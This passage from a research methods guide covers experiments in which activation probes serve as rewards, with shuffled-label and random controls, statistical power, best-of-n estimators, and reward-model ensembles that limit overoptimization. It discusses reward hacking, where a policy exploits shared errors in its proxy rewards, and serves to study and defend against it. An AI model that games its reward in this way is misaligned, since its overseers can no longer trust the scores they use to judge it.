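A probe fitted on shuffled labels shows how well the same procedure does when there is nothing to learn. One shuffle can match the real labels by luck, so the experimenter needs several. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten shuffles across three model seeds, and the average accuracy of its control probes stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of the baseline.

Shuffled-label probes and random directions should also be used as rewards, each in a separate run with a frozen reader. Their scores on the original policy's answers should have the same spread as the real probe's, so that the rewards are equally strong. If the hidden-test score rises by 6 points with the real probe and by 4 with a random direction, most of the gain has little to do with the probe's ability to detect correctness. A random control like this cast doubt on the Goodhart explanation in the robot experiment.

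A random direction also gives a baseline for drift. When an activation with *d* entries changes, on average 1/*d* of the change's squared length lies along a random direction. If 1% of the squared length of a change in a 4,096-entry activation lies along the probe's direction, that is about 41 times the random share. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of baseline for loss gradients, with probes refitted at 19 checkpoints and three seeds each.

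A probe can also score well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. Probes then had to predict these labels from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, which they could do only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task:

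| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest can memorize far more. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4).

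A correctness probe might memorize problems, so its control task gives each problem a random label that all its answers share. The probe can only have memorized problems it was fitted on, so each problem must have some answers in the fitting set and others in the test set. All other splits should keep each problem's answers together.

A second control shuffles the real labels among answers to the same problem. The correctness probe's margin over this control shows whether the probe can separate right from wrong answers to one problem, as best-of-*n* requires. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used an equivalent control that shuffled labels among positions in a chain of thought. Its probes beat that control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

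Selectivity can be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method looked the least selective because it reached 74.5% on a control task, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite. Its explanation is that activations may contain the information needed to predict even random labels. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing similar probes on the same activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that needs less tuning, which is to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations.

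### How many judgements and runs

To distinguish success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent gold judgements for each policy. For 55% and 60%, this is 7.85 × 0.4875/0.0025, or about 1,530. With 449 test problems and one answer to each, the smallest difference she could reliably detect is about 9 points. With 100 prompts, a common number in the probe studies, it is about 20.

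Giving both policies the same problems reduces the number, because the difficulty of a problem affects both scores and partly cancels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² (ω² + σ_A²/*K* + σ_B²/*K*)/δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and *K* the number of answers per problem. ω² is the variance across problems of the true difference between the policies, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of each policy's answers to the same problem. Suppose that the policies' true success rates vary across problems with a variance of 0.083 and a correlation of 0.9. Then ω² is about 0.017 and the two σ² add up to 0.321. With one answer per problem, she needs about 1,060 problems instead of 1,530. With four answers she needs only about 305 problems, but that means roughly 1,220 judgements per policy. Extra answers therefore help when problems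 are scarce, but not when judgements are the main cost.

Answers to the same problem aren't independent, so she has to cluster standard errors by problem. In one of Miller's examples, clustering made the standard error three times as large. She should also score the starting policy twice with fresh samples because, as *evalci* (2026) points out, a model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this check, along with cases where a real difference is known to exist. It also fixes in advance how small a difference has to be to count as none. If she set that threshold at, say, 3 points, she could claim that the gold score didn't fall only if the confidence interval excluded a fall of more than 3 points.

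Choosing the peak after seeing the data also exaggerates the fall that follows it. Suppose the true success rate stays at 60% across ten checkpoints, each with 1,500 independent judgements. The highest measured score will be about 2 points too high on average, so the curve will seem to fall afterwards. The experimenter can avoid this by locating the peak on half of the problems and measuring the fall on the other half.

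More judgements don't reduce the variation between training runs. If runs in the same arm differ with a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a 5-point difference between arms takes about ten runs per arm. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it takes about three. The repeats should also use probes fitted on different samples of labels, because results from a single probe may reflect that probe's weaknesses.

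### Estimating best-of-*n* and predicting the peak

The simplest way to estimate best-of-*n* is to draw *n* new answers each time, which wastes most of them. Coste and colleagues instead sampled *N* answers per prompt and reused them for every *n* up to *N*. They sorted the answers by proxy score, from lowest to highest, and computed

*R̂*ₙ = Σ [C(*i* − 1, *n* − 1)/C(*N*, *n*)] *R*ᵢ,

where *R*ᵢ is the gold score of the answer in position *i*, C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the sum runs from *i* = *n* to *N*. The fraction is the probability that answer *i* has the highest proxy score in a random subset of size *n*. The other *n* − 1 members must then come from the *i* − 1 answers below it.

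For example, suppose four answers, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, have gold scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0. For *n* = 2, the probabilities of selecting them are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the estimate is 0.5. It is 0.25 for *n* = 3 and 0 for *n* = 4. The estimator is unbiased, but when *n* is close to *N* it depends almost entirely on one answer per prompt. Estimates at different *n* also use the same answers, so a smooth curve isn't evidence of precision.

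This method also requires fewer gold labels. With *N* = 1,000 and *n* = 100, the selected answer is among the top 50 by proxy score about 99.5% of the time, so the programmers could skip gold-labeling the rest. Sampling still takes a lot of compute at large *n*. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

The experimenter fits each arm's curve at low divergence and records its predictions for high divergence before collecting any data there. She fixes the formula and a cut-off, such as 6.25 nats for best-of-*n*, in advance. Suppose the true curve has α = 0.3 and β = 0.05, which puts the peak at 9 nats. If she measures the gold score at the five low divergences above, with 1,500 judgements each, the 95% interval for the peak runs from about 6 to 12 nats. With 100 judgements each, it runs from roughly 1 to 25 nats, and the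 prediction is nearly useless. These intervals assume independent errors and a known starting score. After collecting the high-divergence data, she compares the formula's error there with the error from a simple alternative, such as assuming that the gold score stays at its last low-divergence value.

### What an ensemble of readouts can add

An ensemble combines several proxies so that a policy can't succeed by exploiting only one. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance between members. Under best-of-*n*, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization up to about 8.4 nats, even with a quarter of the labels wrong. The mean overoptimized with the noisy labels. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance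 penalty reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

An ensemble provides these benefits only if its members make different errors. If five probes each independently overrate 2% of wrong programs, all five overrate the same wrong program about three times in a billion. If they all overrate the same 2%, taking the minimum score is no better than using one probe, and a variance penalty does nothing because the members agree. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all members shared some error patterns. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

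Probes on the same activations are likely to be even less diverse. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so changing the random seed gives the same probe. Averaging linear probes at one layer gives another linear probe, since the mean of *w*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ equals the mean weight vector times *h* plus the mean offset. The nearest evidence from reward models is a comparison cited in *UMM-RM* (2025), in which separately adapted networks resisted reward hacking better than linear ensembles.

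Libon and colleagues' 16 non-linear probes also work like a minimum, yet with fixed weights they reduced harm slightly less than one linear probe did. Each probe covered only some of the harmful examples, so they weren't 16 complete detectors, but the result suggests that using more probes does little by itself to protect against backpropagation.

The experimenter could therefore compare three ensembles of five probes each: one with probes fitted on different labels at the same layer, one with probes at different layers, and one with probes on different frozen models. Before training, she can measure how often the members of each ensemble overrate the same wrong programs. She should repeat the measurement on answers from late in training, when optimization may have found the errors that the members share.

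### What to report

Other researchers can compare the curves only if the report states:

- the probe's layer, token position, capacity, number of labels and source of labels, with its AUROC both overall and within problems
- which model the probe read, and whether its weights or offset changed during training
- the reference policy, the order of the two policies in the KL divergence, the estimator, the prompts, and whether the figures are per token or per answer
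- the units of each score, and any conversion from raw scores to probabilities
- the gold scores at the start, peak and end, with the number of problems, answers and runs behind each point, and standard errors that allow for repeated problems
- the optimizer's settings, any KL penalty, and the rules for stopping runs and choosing checkpoints
- the prediction made from low divergence, and every run, including failed ones

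Coste and colleagues warn that their best-of-*n* and PPO plots have different KL scales, partly because they calculated the KL divergence differently for each method. If an experiment publishes its sampled answers with their log-probabilities under both policies, others can recalculate the divergence. If it also publishes the live and frozen scores and both gold judgements for each answer, they can test a new gold without repeating the training.
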